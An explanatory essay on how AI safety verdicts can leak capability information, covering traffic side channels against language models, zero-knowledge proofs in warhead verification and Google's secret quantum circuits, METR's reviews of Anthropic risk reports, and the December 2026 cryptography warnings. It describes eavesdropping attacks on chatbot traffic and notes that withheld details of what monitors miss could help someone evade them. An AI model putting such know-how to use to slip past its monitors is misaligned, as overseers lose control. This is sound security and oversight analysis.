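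Free text can carry far more information than a five-level category. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) uses an average of 4.52 characters per token, so a 100-token explanation has about 450 characters and carries something like 450 bits, nearly 200 times as much as the category. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the absolute limit for 100 tokens is 1,661 bits, over 700 times as much as the category.

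Much of an explanation would repeat what the asker submitted or vary only in style, so the leakage about capability would be smaller than these figures, though a designer would struggle to prove how much smaller. Bertran and colleagues compressed the agent's recipe to 16 tokens, and a 100-token explanation could hold six copies of it.

Without an explanation, a developer who receives only "high risk" doesn't learn what to change and can't tell whether the predictor has misread the design.

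### Evidence from language models

Most research on these channels in language models concerns eavesdroppers who can record a user's encrypted traffic but can't decrypt it. Many chatbots stream their replies, sending each piece of text as soon as it is ready, so packet sizes and timing depend on the text. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises early work in which Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses from token lengths and inferred the topic of 53%.

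McDonald and Bar Or, at Microsoft, tried to detect a single topic in the traffic of 28 models from major providers. They sent each model 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each one many times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from packet sizes and timings. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that accounts for both missed conversations and false alarms.

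Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) projects that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, an eavesdropper could find a fifth of those conversations without any false alarms for 17 models. The paper cautions that these projections depend on the volume and variety of the test data.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI responded by adding random text of varying length to its streamed replies, and Microsoft later did the same on Azure. Mistral made a similar change and xAI deployed a fix, but some other providers declined or did not reply. On one Azure model, the random text lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. On another model, which was unusually hard to protect, sending tokens in groups of five or injecting fake packets lowered the score by a similar amount. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure too small to matter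 in practice. A predictor can protect a short verdict better than random padding would, by sending it all at once at a fixed length.

A reply sent all at once can still reveal the verdict if its length varies. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, had language models classify texts and explain their choices. The explanations tended to be longer for some classes than others, and longer explanations took more time to write. Response time alone let the researchers infer the class that OpenAI's GPT-4o had chosen in about 75% of cases. If a predictor's explanations of "dangerous" verdicts were usually longer, an eavesdropper could likewise infer the verdict without reading the text.

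Leaks of this kind persist in more recent tests. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models and 2,838 runs in which teams of agents worked together. Their classifiers identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, the type of question (out of six) with 76.7%, and a team's type of task (out of ten) with up to 90.7%. Rewording the questions made the model harder to identify but did not hide it. These figures come from a setting that favours the eavesdropper, who has labelled examples of every possibility.

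Making a system faster can also create a side channel. In speculative decoding, a system drafts several tokens at once and keeps those that pass a check. The number it keeps depends on the text, and according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), packet sizes can reveal that number well enough to identify a user's query with over 90% accuracy. Caches, which store earlier work for reuse, can expose other users' prompts because a prompt similar to an earlier one gets a faster response. A predictor that stores its random choice for each design, as the three-answer format requires, must therefore take as long to return a stored answer as a new one.

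Filters can also leak information. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that stop a language model from repeating its training data word for word. When such a filter visibly blocks text, it reveals that the text was in the training data. The researchers used this to determine when the training data for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, ended. They also extracted private cryptographic keys from another model's training data, and found that this kind of attack can work even if the model has not memorised the keys.

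A filter that visibly cuts capability detail from a predictor's explanations could hint at what it removed, much like a refusal that names what it is hiding. A template avoids this because it has no free text to cut.

Debenedetti and colleagues also examined filters that detect attacks by comparing questions from different users. A user can learn what others have asked from such a filter. A leakage budget shared by all askers needs similar comparisons to recognise related designs, so a sudden refusal could show a rival that someone else is working on the same idea.

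### What the recipient does next

No template or release time can hide what a developer visibly does after receiving a verdict. Suppose 90% of developers who receive a "dangerous" verdict stop work, and 20% of those who receive a "safe" verdict stop for other reasons, such as running out of money. A rival who knows these rates and sees a developer stop can raise their estimate of the probability that the design is capable from 20% to 37%, without seeing the verdict.

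Other reactions can reveal more. If a developer responds by hiring security staff and isolating its computers, a rival may infer that the verdict was bad and that the developer expects the agent to work, since few companies would pay to contain one that didn't. Outsiders draw similar inferences from official behaviour, as they did in December 2026 when US officials urged a faster change of encryption standards.

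Developers can apply the idea of fixed release times to their own conduct, for example by making no visible change to a project for 60 days after any verdict. The delay makes it harder to tell whether the verdict caused a later change. But a verdict is useful only if it eventually changes what some developers do. A company may be able to hide a cancelled project, but a regulator that blocks one may have to announce its decision.

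## Checking a verdict whose grounds are hidden

A regulator that blocks a design based on a predictor's verdict may have to withhold its reasons, because they could contain capability detail. The developer then can't tell whether the predictor misread the design, and the public has no way to check whether someone altered the verdict. Cryptographers and arms-control researchers have found ways to check some claims while keeping the evidence secret. Some AI companies have instead let outside reviewers read the evidence in private.

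### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called its hash. With a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Publishing a document's hash therefore commits the publisher to that document. If they release the document later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that nothing has changed. A predictor's operator could publish each verdict with a hash of the full reasoning behind it, and hand over the reasoning if a court or auditor asked for it.

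Short or predictable documents need a long random number added before hashing. Otherwise, if a document contained only the word "safe" or "dangerous", a reader could hash both words and see which one matched.

A commitment stops the operator from rewriting the reasoning afterwards, but it doesn't show that the reasoning supports the verdict. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An honest prover must be able to prove a true statement, and a cheating prover must almost always fail to prove a false one. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015).

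*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) gives an example with marbles. Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles in them. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob checks that the totals match. He doesn't know how many marbles those buckets already held, so he learns almost nothing from the totals about how many marbles each bag held.

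If one bag held three marbles fewer than the other, Alice could cheat only by preparing a pair of buckets that differed by three the other way. She would succeed only if Bob left that pair uncounted, which has a probability of one in ten. If they run the procedure three times, her chance of success falls to one in a thousand.

Bob still learns that the bags match. Similarly, a zero-knowledge proof can protect the grounds for a safety verdict, but not what readers infer from the verdict itself. In the running example, a perfect zero-knowledge proof of "this design is dangerous" would still raise a reader's belief that the design is capable from 20% to 71%. The proof can even increase the leakage by removing doubt about the verdict. Without it, a reader who thinks that a quarter of verdicts are wrong would move only to 31%, as with the randomly flipped verdicts.

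### Red and green lights

Arms-control inspectors need to be confident that an object is a real warhead while learning nothing about how it works, which *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) calls a paradox. The traditional solution is an information barrier, which a UK government paper describes as a device that processes measurements and gives only "a pass/fail answer relative to predetermined criteria". The UK and Norway each built a prototype from a joint design. According to Hoibraten (2011), the design combined a gamma-ray detector with a control unit that showed a green light if fissile material was present and a red light if not. In the UK-Norway exercise, a cobalt-60 source stood in for the fissile material.

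The warhead's owner must be sure that the box doesn't store or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors must be sure that nobody has rigged the green light. The second assurance is hard to get because the owner usually keeps the equipment between inspections. Glaser and colleagues argue that information barriers make both assurances harder to get by adding complexity to inspection systems.

A predictor that reads a confidential design and returns one of a few preset answers is also an information barrier. The developer has to trust the operator not to keep or sell the design, and outsiders have to trust that the operator hasn't changed the answer.

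Designers of a barrier must also decide what the green light means. In the attribute approach, it means the object has certain agreed properties, such as more than a minimum mass of plutonium. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency took this approach in their Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002. But an owner who knows the thresholds also knows how much material they can remove without detection. A developer who knows a predictor's risk threshold could similarly adjust a design until it just passes.

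The alternative is to compare each object with a template, a reference warhead that the inspectors accept as genuine. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's protocol, published in full in 2014, does this without recording the sensitive measurements. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes how an inspection could work. The owner first exposes each detector to the number of neutrons that, added to those the reference warhead would let through, makes a fixed total.

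Suppose a detector with nothing in front of it would count 1,000 neutrons, and the reference warhead lets 300 through at one position and 700 at another. The owner preloads the first detector with 700 counts and the second with 300. After the inspectors expose an identical warhead to the beam, both detectors read about 1,000, which the inspectors could have predicted without any measurement. If the owner has replaced some of the material and the warhead now lets 350 neutrons through at the first position, that detector reads about 1,050, which shows that the warhead is a fake.

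The owner could try to cheat by preparing preloads that suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors randomly assign the sets of preloaded detectors to the objects, including the reference. Philippe and colleagues calculate that with ten objects, and a 10% chance that a mismatched pair passes, the owner's best strategy succeeds at most 19% of the time. Repeating the test further lowers the owner's chance of success.

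Philippe and colleagues tested the method on patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. It confirmed a pattern identical to the reference and could detect patterns that differed significantly. A mismatch also leaves traces of the object's structure on the detectors, so an owner who cheats risks revealing secrets. The researchers see this risk as a possible deterrent.

The scheme depends on the reference warhead being authentic. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) calls it an open question how inspectors could first establish that a template is authentic. Newer research, such as *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), still relies on a previously authenticated "golden copy". For the separate task of tracking declared warheads, *Cryptographic Data Exchange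 for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a software prototype that combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs.

### What a proof can be about

The warhead protocol proves only that one object matches another, so nobody has to define what makes a warhead dangerous. Zero-knowledge proofs in software need a similarly precise claim, such as that a fixed object, often identified by its hash, passes a test that a program can run. Both sides must also agree beforehand that passing the test settles the question they care about.

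The claim "this agent is safe" rarely meets these conditions. No known program can determine whether an agent is safe, because safety depends on the agent's tasks, its tools and how it behaves in situations nobody has thought of. A new design also has no template, and although an exact copy of an approved agent has one, anyone can recognise the copy by its hash without a predictor's help.

Narrower claims are easier to prove. An operator could try to prove that "the predictor with this hash, given the design with this hash, returned 'dangerous'". A regulator could publish that proof without publishing the design, and readers would know that nobody had altered the answer or substituted another predictor, though not whether the predictor was right. The proof might also be impractical for a large predictor, because current tools have to account for every step of a computation.

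### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026, researchers at Google Quantum AI and their co-authors used a zero-knowledge proof to report a dangerous result without revealing its details. A large enough quantum computer running Shor's algorithm could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much of the internet's traffic. The researchers had found a way to run the algorithm's most demanding step, the addition of two points on a curve, with far fewer resources.

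Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) published upper limits on the resources needed by two circuits for this step in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. One needs at most 1,175 logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other needs at most 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. An attack repeats the step 28 times, so with the first circuit it needs at most 1,200 qubits and 90 million gates in total. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could finish the attack in minutes, nearly 20 times fewer qubits than in earlier estimates.

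Google's researchers had previously published such circuits in full, including those for attacking RSA encryption. This time they argued that a detailed blueprint could help attackers, and that cryptocurrencies would take a long time to fix. Software companies often keep a flaw secret until users have time to install a repair, and Babbush and colleagues wanted to apply the same principle. But they thought estimates of the resources an attack would need had to be public, because people who overestimated the difficulty might put off switching to safer encryption.

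In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had consulted the US government, and urged other research teams to follow its example. They also wanted to give evidence for their figures, since an unsupported claim could damage the confidence that a currency's value depends on.

The proof shows that the authors ran a public checking program on a secret circuit and that the circuit passed. The program does four things:

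- It computes the circuit's SHA-256 hash, which becomes public.
- It uses the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random-looking test inputs, so the authors can't pick inputs that suit the circuit.
- It simulates the circuit on each input and compares the result with the correct answer.
- It counts the qubits and gates and checks that they are within the stated limits.

A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would have at most a 0.99^9,024 chance, or about 2^−130, of passing all 9,024 tests. An error rate of 1% is acceptable here because it makes the attack fail at most 1% of the time, but it would be too high for an agent. An agent that caused a catastrophe in one task out of a million would pass 9,024 random tests about 99% of the time, even if a program could recognise every catastrophe.

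Symbolic Software's *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* notes that the proof covers only the point addition. Readers must use published methods and ordinary reasoning to estimate the resources a full attack would need. They can verify the claim the authors chose to prove, but can't look for mistakes elsewhere or improve the circuits. Symbolic Software, a cryptography firm, still advised all its clients to design new systems with encryption that resists quantum computers, because an unnecessary upgrade would cost far less than a broken system. For the same reason, a developer might accept an unexplained safety warning if acting on it meant only a short delay, but would probably want better evidence before cancelling a project.

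Babbush and colleagues acknowledge that the proof's statement also revealed two of their circuits' techniques, both of which experts would have expected. The low qubit count was informative too. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains that one well-known family of circuits uses about 512 extra qubits to keep a calculation reversible. If Google's circuits belonged to that family, they had to avoid using these extra qubits.

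### A forgery and a reproduction

Trail of Bits, a security company, published its own proof in April 2026, two weeks after Google's. The proof appeared to show a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, and it passed Google's verification. The company had found mistakes in the checking program rather than a better circuit.

The program did not check that each operation in the circuit had a valid code. Given a carefully chosen invalid code, it carried out a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also let a gate use the same qubit as both input and output, which allowed the circuit to erase information in a way that a real quantum circuit can't. Without the invalid codes, the program would have counted almost six million Toffoli gates in the forged circuit.

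Google fixed the program, and the mistakes did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits found them only because Google had released the checking code with good documentation. Trail of Bits concluded that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers, but do not eliminate it. A regulator who relied on a proof about a predictor would also need someone to examine the checking code, which could be public even if the design was not.

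The secret lasted about two months. In June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) presented complete circuits with slightly more qubits and fewer Toffoli gates than Google's. The main idea is to run a classic division algorithm once, recording each decision it makes, and then replay the record to finish the calculation, which takes less memory than doing both parts together. Schrottenloher took the idea from a paper that members of the Google team had written about a different quantum algorithm. *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) dates that paper to October 2025, five months before the proof.

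*Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (Long, Pender and colleagues, September 2026) reports results from ECDSA.Fail, a public contest in which people and AI agents improved one another's circuits. More than a hundred participants joined in the first eight weeks.

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
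| Babbush and colleagues, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits, forged | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Long and colleagues, contest version | 1,151 | 1.30 million |
| Long and colleagues, adapted for an attack | 1,419 | 1.36 million |

The last two rows are not strictly comparable with the others. The contest version adds a point that is known in advance, whereas a real attack must select the point during the quantum computation. Long and colleagues also count resources differently and use different evidence of correctness, so they do not claim that their circuits are better in every respect.

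### Why Gidney gave up on secrecy

Craig Gidney, a co-author of the Google paper, had found the more efficient method a year earlier and intended to publish it openly. Others objected, and the zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. On the day Schrottenloher's circuits appeared, Gidney (2026) wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the team had not expected the secret to last the year, because anyone could combine the ideas in its earlier papers. Gidney also gave three reasons why this kind of secrecy would fail even without such clues.

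Announcing a secret solution can draw attention to the problem. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thinks such an announcement could easily multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. A public point-addition challenge was already being set up as a direct result of the paper.

Knowing that a solution exists also helps people find it. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics after mistaking them for homework. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a problem has a solution within reach, and that if it does, each month of work has a 10% chance of finding it. The first month then has a 2% chance of success. After six failed months, the chance for the next month is down to about 1.2%, because each failure makes it less likely that a solution is within reach. If someone proves that they have a solution,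 the monthly chance rises to 10% and stays there.

The proof in this example conveys only about 2.3 bits, but it could easily determine whether the researcher starts work and whether they continue after early failures. A safety verdict can have a similar but weaker effect. If a verdict of "dangerous" raised the researcher's belief that an approach works from 20% to 71%, the chance of success in the first month would rise from 2% to about 7%.

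Gidney's remaining reason is that a proof shows who holds the secret, and therefore whom to threaten or coerce. The operator of a predictor would be an especially attractive target because it would hold the reasoning behind verdicts on many designs.

Gidney concluded, "We should just publish openly." Ivezic agrees, and considers it a contradiction to hide a circuit while publishing its resource requirements in a field that builds on shared techniques. But this case is weaker evidence for the general claim than it might seem, because Schrottenloher was already an expert on the problem and got the central idea from the Google team's own paper. Nobody knows how long the circuit would have stayed secret without that paper.

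It is also unclear how much the announcement sped things up. Other groups were already working on the problem, and one released a related method within days of Google's paper, too soon for the announcement to have prompted the work. Besides proving that a solution existed, the announcement gave target figures and described the overall structure of the attack. Schrottenloher adopted some of that structure, including the number of point additions. We therefore can't tell from this case how much it helped to know that a solution existed and how much these hints helped. The case also didn't test Gidney's worry about coercion.

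There is also a selection effect, because people write more about secrets that someone uncovers than about secrets that hold for ten years. No existing quantum computer can run these circuits, so the case doesn't show whether a two-month delay would have prevented any harm.

Hiding the grounds for a safety verdict offers little protection if rivals can reconstruct them from the operator's other publications, including other verdicts. An operator would therefore have to check each verdict against everything already public. A leakage budget faces the same problem with related questions.

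### Reviewers who see the evidence

If a claim is too vague for a proof, an outside reviewer can read the evidence and report a conclusion. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this several times for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with redactions, argues that its models pose a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend.

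In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

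Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold those examples, since details of what monitors miss could help someone evade the monitors. But the review shows that redactions can make a public report misleading even if every remaining sentence is true. The reviewers could correct the misleading impression without publishing the examples. Readers still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring is, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

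These reviewers worked only from the internal report, without access to the data behind it, and Anthropic could have redacted their review or vetoed its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a right of veto makes missing reviews hard to interpret, because the public can't tell whether a company blocked a review or nobody wrote one.

In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had much wider access for this assessment, under terms that dealt with part of this problem. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended heavily on it. METR was also free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed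 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

This is probably the closest existing example of a safety verdict published without its capability detail. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. The list is a useful compromise because readers learn where the argument rests on hidden evidence, though rivals also learn which subjects Anthropic considers worth hiding.

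METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what cleared reviewers can add to a coarse public statement. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the public report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. Readers of the public statement could not have told whether the factor was 1.2 or 1.97, which matters a great deal to anyone watching for a threshold of two.

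Reviewers face the same two demands as an information barrier. The company has to trust that they won't leak what they read, and the public has to trust that they are competent and independent. A reviewer's memory can't be erased afterwards like a detector's, and a reviewer who has read several companies' secrets becomes another target for the pressure Gidney describes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) already covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

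Cryptographic commitments could make such reviews easier to check. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of an earlier Anthropic report and expected the public version to match the later one in content but not necessarily in wording. If Anthropic had published a hash of each full version, and METR had cited the hash of the version it approved, an auditor with access to the documents could later confirm exactly which text that was.

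## The cryptography warnings of December 2026

In December 2026, US officials and AI companies warned that some of the cryptography protecting the internet was weaker than people had thought, but did not say which. Google's zero-knowledge disclosure in March had named the system at risk and hidden only the circuits. The December warnings withheld the name as well, but an expert reader worked out within hours what it probably was.

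### Four days of statements

The warnings concern public-key cryptography, which lets two computers set up an encrypted connection or check a signature without first sharing a secret. Most of it relies on RSA or elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could break both, so the US standards agency, NIST, has approved post-quantum replacements. The main ones, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on mathematical structures called lattices.

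Two pieces of news on November 30 had already caused alarm. Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, including a theoretical attack requiring an impossibly large quantum computer. *The Information* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), the fields Chen listed included factoring, discrete logarithms and lattice problems. RSA depends on factoring being hard, and elliptic-curve cryptography depends on a kind of discrete logarithm being hard, so the list covered nearly every candidate and revealed little about which systems might be vulnerable.

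On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that these discoveries, combined with existing concerns about quantum computing, made a "significant threat". An accompanying advisory listed algorithms to look for and acceptable substitutes. The same day, however, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the call for a faster switch.

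Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed the discovery the next day. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". The centre added that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use, not the lattice standards, and that there was no immediate threat.

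On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithm and said they were not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines.

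### Inference by elimination

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the Go programming language's cryptography library, published an analysis on the day of the advisory. The following steps are inferences, because neither the agencies nor the companies had named the affected system.

The remedy gave a clue to where the weakness was. ML-KEM and ML-DSA replace older public-key algorithms, so the weakness had to be in one of those older algorithms, not in the ciphers that encrypt data once a connection is set up. It was also unlikely to be in ML-KEM or ML-DSA, since the NSA was telling people to switch to them quickly.

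For the older algorithms, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) compared what the NSA told operators to look for with what it still accepted.

| Candidate | NSA guidance | Still a suspect? |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Switch to these | No |
| RSA | 3,072-bit keys accepted as a stopgap, 2,048-bit keys for some older systems | No |
| Larger elliptic curves (P-384, P-521) | Not flagged; P-384 accepted as a stopgap | No |
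| Diffie-Hellman and DSA without elliptic curves | Outdated forms flagged | Probably not |
| 256-bit elliptic curves (P-256, Curve25519) | Flagged | Yes |
| Pairing-based cryptography | Flagged | Yes |

The advisory flagged P-256 only indirectly, by telling operators to look for elliptic curves "other than P-384 or P-521". Valsorda discounted the outdated forms of Diffie-Hellman and DSA because they have almost disappeared from the internet. Most pairing-based cryptography uses groups of about 256 bits, so the last two rows could share one weakness. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", probably because of an attack that runs on ordinary computers.

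Suppose a reader initially believed that exactly one of the six candidates was weak, and that each was equally likely to be the weak one. Ruling out the first leaves five and conveys log2(6/5), or 0.26 bits. Ruling out the fourth reduces the remaining candidates from three to two and conveys 0.58 bits. The four reassurances together convey 1.58 bits, and a fifth would convey one more bit and identify the weak system. An official who cleared each reassurance separately could therefore miss how much the later ones reveal. A regulator who announced that one of six designs was dangerous and then approved five of them would have the same problem.

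### How good the evidence was

The list of flagged algorithms is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, point out that the guidance does not call any of them broken or weakened, and that none was approved for national security systems anyway. The NSA might have published the same list if the AI companies had found a flaw in something else.

The stopgaps are more informative, because an agency that knew of a serious flaw in RSA would be unlikely to recommend it, even for a short time. The NSA also departed from its earlier advice by accepting a hybrid method that combines ML-KEM with an elliptic curve. Valsorda attributes this to haste, since the hybrid is the most widely available option. The change is therefore evidence of urgency, but not much evidence of which system is weak.

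The computer scientist Steve Bellovin reached a similar conclusion in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026). He took the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI had made no progress on factoring, but he drew on Valsorda's analysis, so this isn't independent confirmation. The *Financial Times* separately ruled out the same candidate by reporting that the discovery did not break RSA-2048, which uses 2,048-bit keys.

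Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, adds that Google Chrome was dropping only certificates that use P-256. If Google acted on a private briefing, this would be an example of a recipient's behaviour revealing a verdict. But Google could also have been responding to the public advisory, as everyone else was.

Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had received a briefing. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, a collection of reactions, quotes Prince's advice to "assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography" was affected. This conflicts with Valsorda's reading if Prince meant it literally, but it may have been a precaution. A warning that covers both RSA and elliptic curves also reveals less than one that covers only 256-bit curves, though anyone who followed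 it could not use RSA as a stopgap.

Later news has partly supported Valsorda. On December 7, the *New York Times*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) repeats the report's claim that exploiting it would not require a quantum computer. But *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026) notes that nobody had said which curves were affected and that the newspaper could not determine how severe the weakness was. One source said that only a weaker version appeared to be exposed. That would fit a flaw that affects 256-bit curves but not P-384, though the flaw could also be narrower.

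The security researcher Bruce Schneier had heard from "a reliable source" that P-256 was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. To a cryptographer, an algorithm can be broken if an attack takes less work than the algorithm was designed to require, even if the attack is still impractical. By December 8, press reports had fairly well established the family of systems, but the specific curves were still an inference.

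### What stayed secret

The statements probably revealed which systems were weak, but they do not explain how to attack them. Someone who concludes that P-256 is vulnerable still has to find the mathematics for an attack. The companies therefore concealed the method much more effectively than the name of the algorithm.

The warnings could still help an attacker in other ways. Naming elliptic curves helped little by itself, because they protect so much that they were already an obvious target. Learning that a search could succeed was more useful, as with Google's circuits. The companies also disclosed that two laboratories had separately used AI models to find weaknesses. A rival with a strong model could infer that success did not depend on an insight that only one company had.

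The dates soon became public. Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* that, according to the *New York Times*'s sources, Anthropic had known of the weakness since at least October and OpenAI replicated the finding in November. If OpenAI knew of Anthropic's result when it started, its success is weaker evidence that others could find the weakness unprompted. The phrase "separately found" in the joint statement does not settle whether it did.

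### What defenders needed to know

The three-answer format works because danger and capability overlap only partly. But in December, defenders needed to know almost exactly what officials were withholding. Anyone told to replace 256-bit curves first can infer that those curves are the problem.

Officials also could not easily have left out the reassurances. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic's papers had raised doubts about the lattice mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. If officials had refused to comment on those standards, operators might reasonably have wondered whether the replacements were any safer than what they had. Operators also needed the stopgaps, because ML-DSA is not yet widely available for some uses, such as website certificates. Valsorda planned to move connections to ML-KEM hybrids as soon as possible, and to use RSA or P-384 for signatures where ML-DSA was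 not an option.

Once officials had cleared several systems for good practical reasons, their silence about the rest became informative, as happens with "neither confirm nor deny" replies. They could have avoided this by telling everyone to replace all the older algorithms at once, but that would have left many operators with no workable option in the meantime.

They could instead have named the affected systems and withheld only the method. This would have revealed little more to experts. If a reader was already 80% sure, by elimination, that 256-bit curves were weak, official confirmation would have added log2(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits. Naming the systems would have helped ordinary administrators much more, since few know the NSA's standing recommendations well enough to notice what a list leaves out. A capable foreign intelligence service could easily do Valsorda's analysis, so the vagueness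 probably hid more from defenders than from the attackers that officials had most reason to worry about.

Vagueness still has some merit because it leaves rivals in some doubt. A rival deciding whether to spend heavily on a search may care about the difference between 80% confidence and certainty. Officials may also have known details that would have made a precise warning misleading, for instance if the weakness affected only some uses of a curve.

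### Costs of a vague warning

The most immediate effect was confusion about urgency. On the same day, the same agency issued the instruction to "immediately accelerate" and the assurance that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda suggested that the calmer statement was for the general public, and that the attack might be barely practical and very expensive. Bellovin's explanation was that the NSA has secrets to protect for 75 years or more. An adversary can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them decades later, which matters far more to a spy agency than to someone buying books online.

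Advice from other experts varied too. Prince called the switch urgent but, according to Shostack's *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (2026), then retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack found "not very clear". Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and described the switch as a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. Richard Horne, head of the British agency, urged organisations with sensitive data or critical systems to speed up but recommended "a measured approach" for most users. Much of this advice is compatible once the audience for each piece is clear, but a reader who saw only one piece could get the wrong idea.

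Journalists misread the warning in both directions. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) claimed more in its headline than the NSA had. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the advisory to Anthropic's lattice papers, a connection the companies ruled out three days later. That mistake could have done real damage because it cast doubt on the standards the NSA wanted people to adopt.

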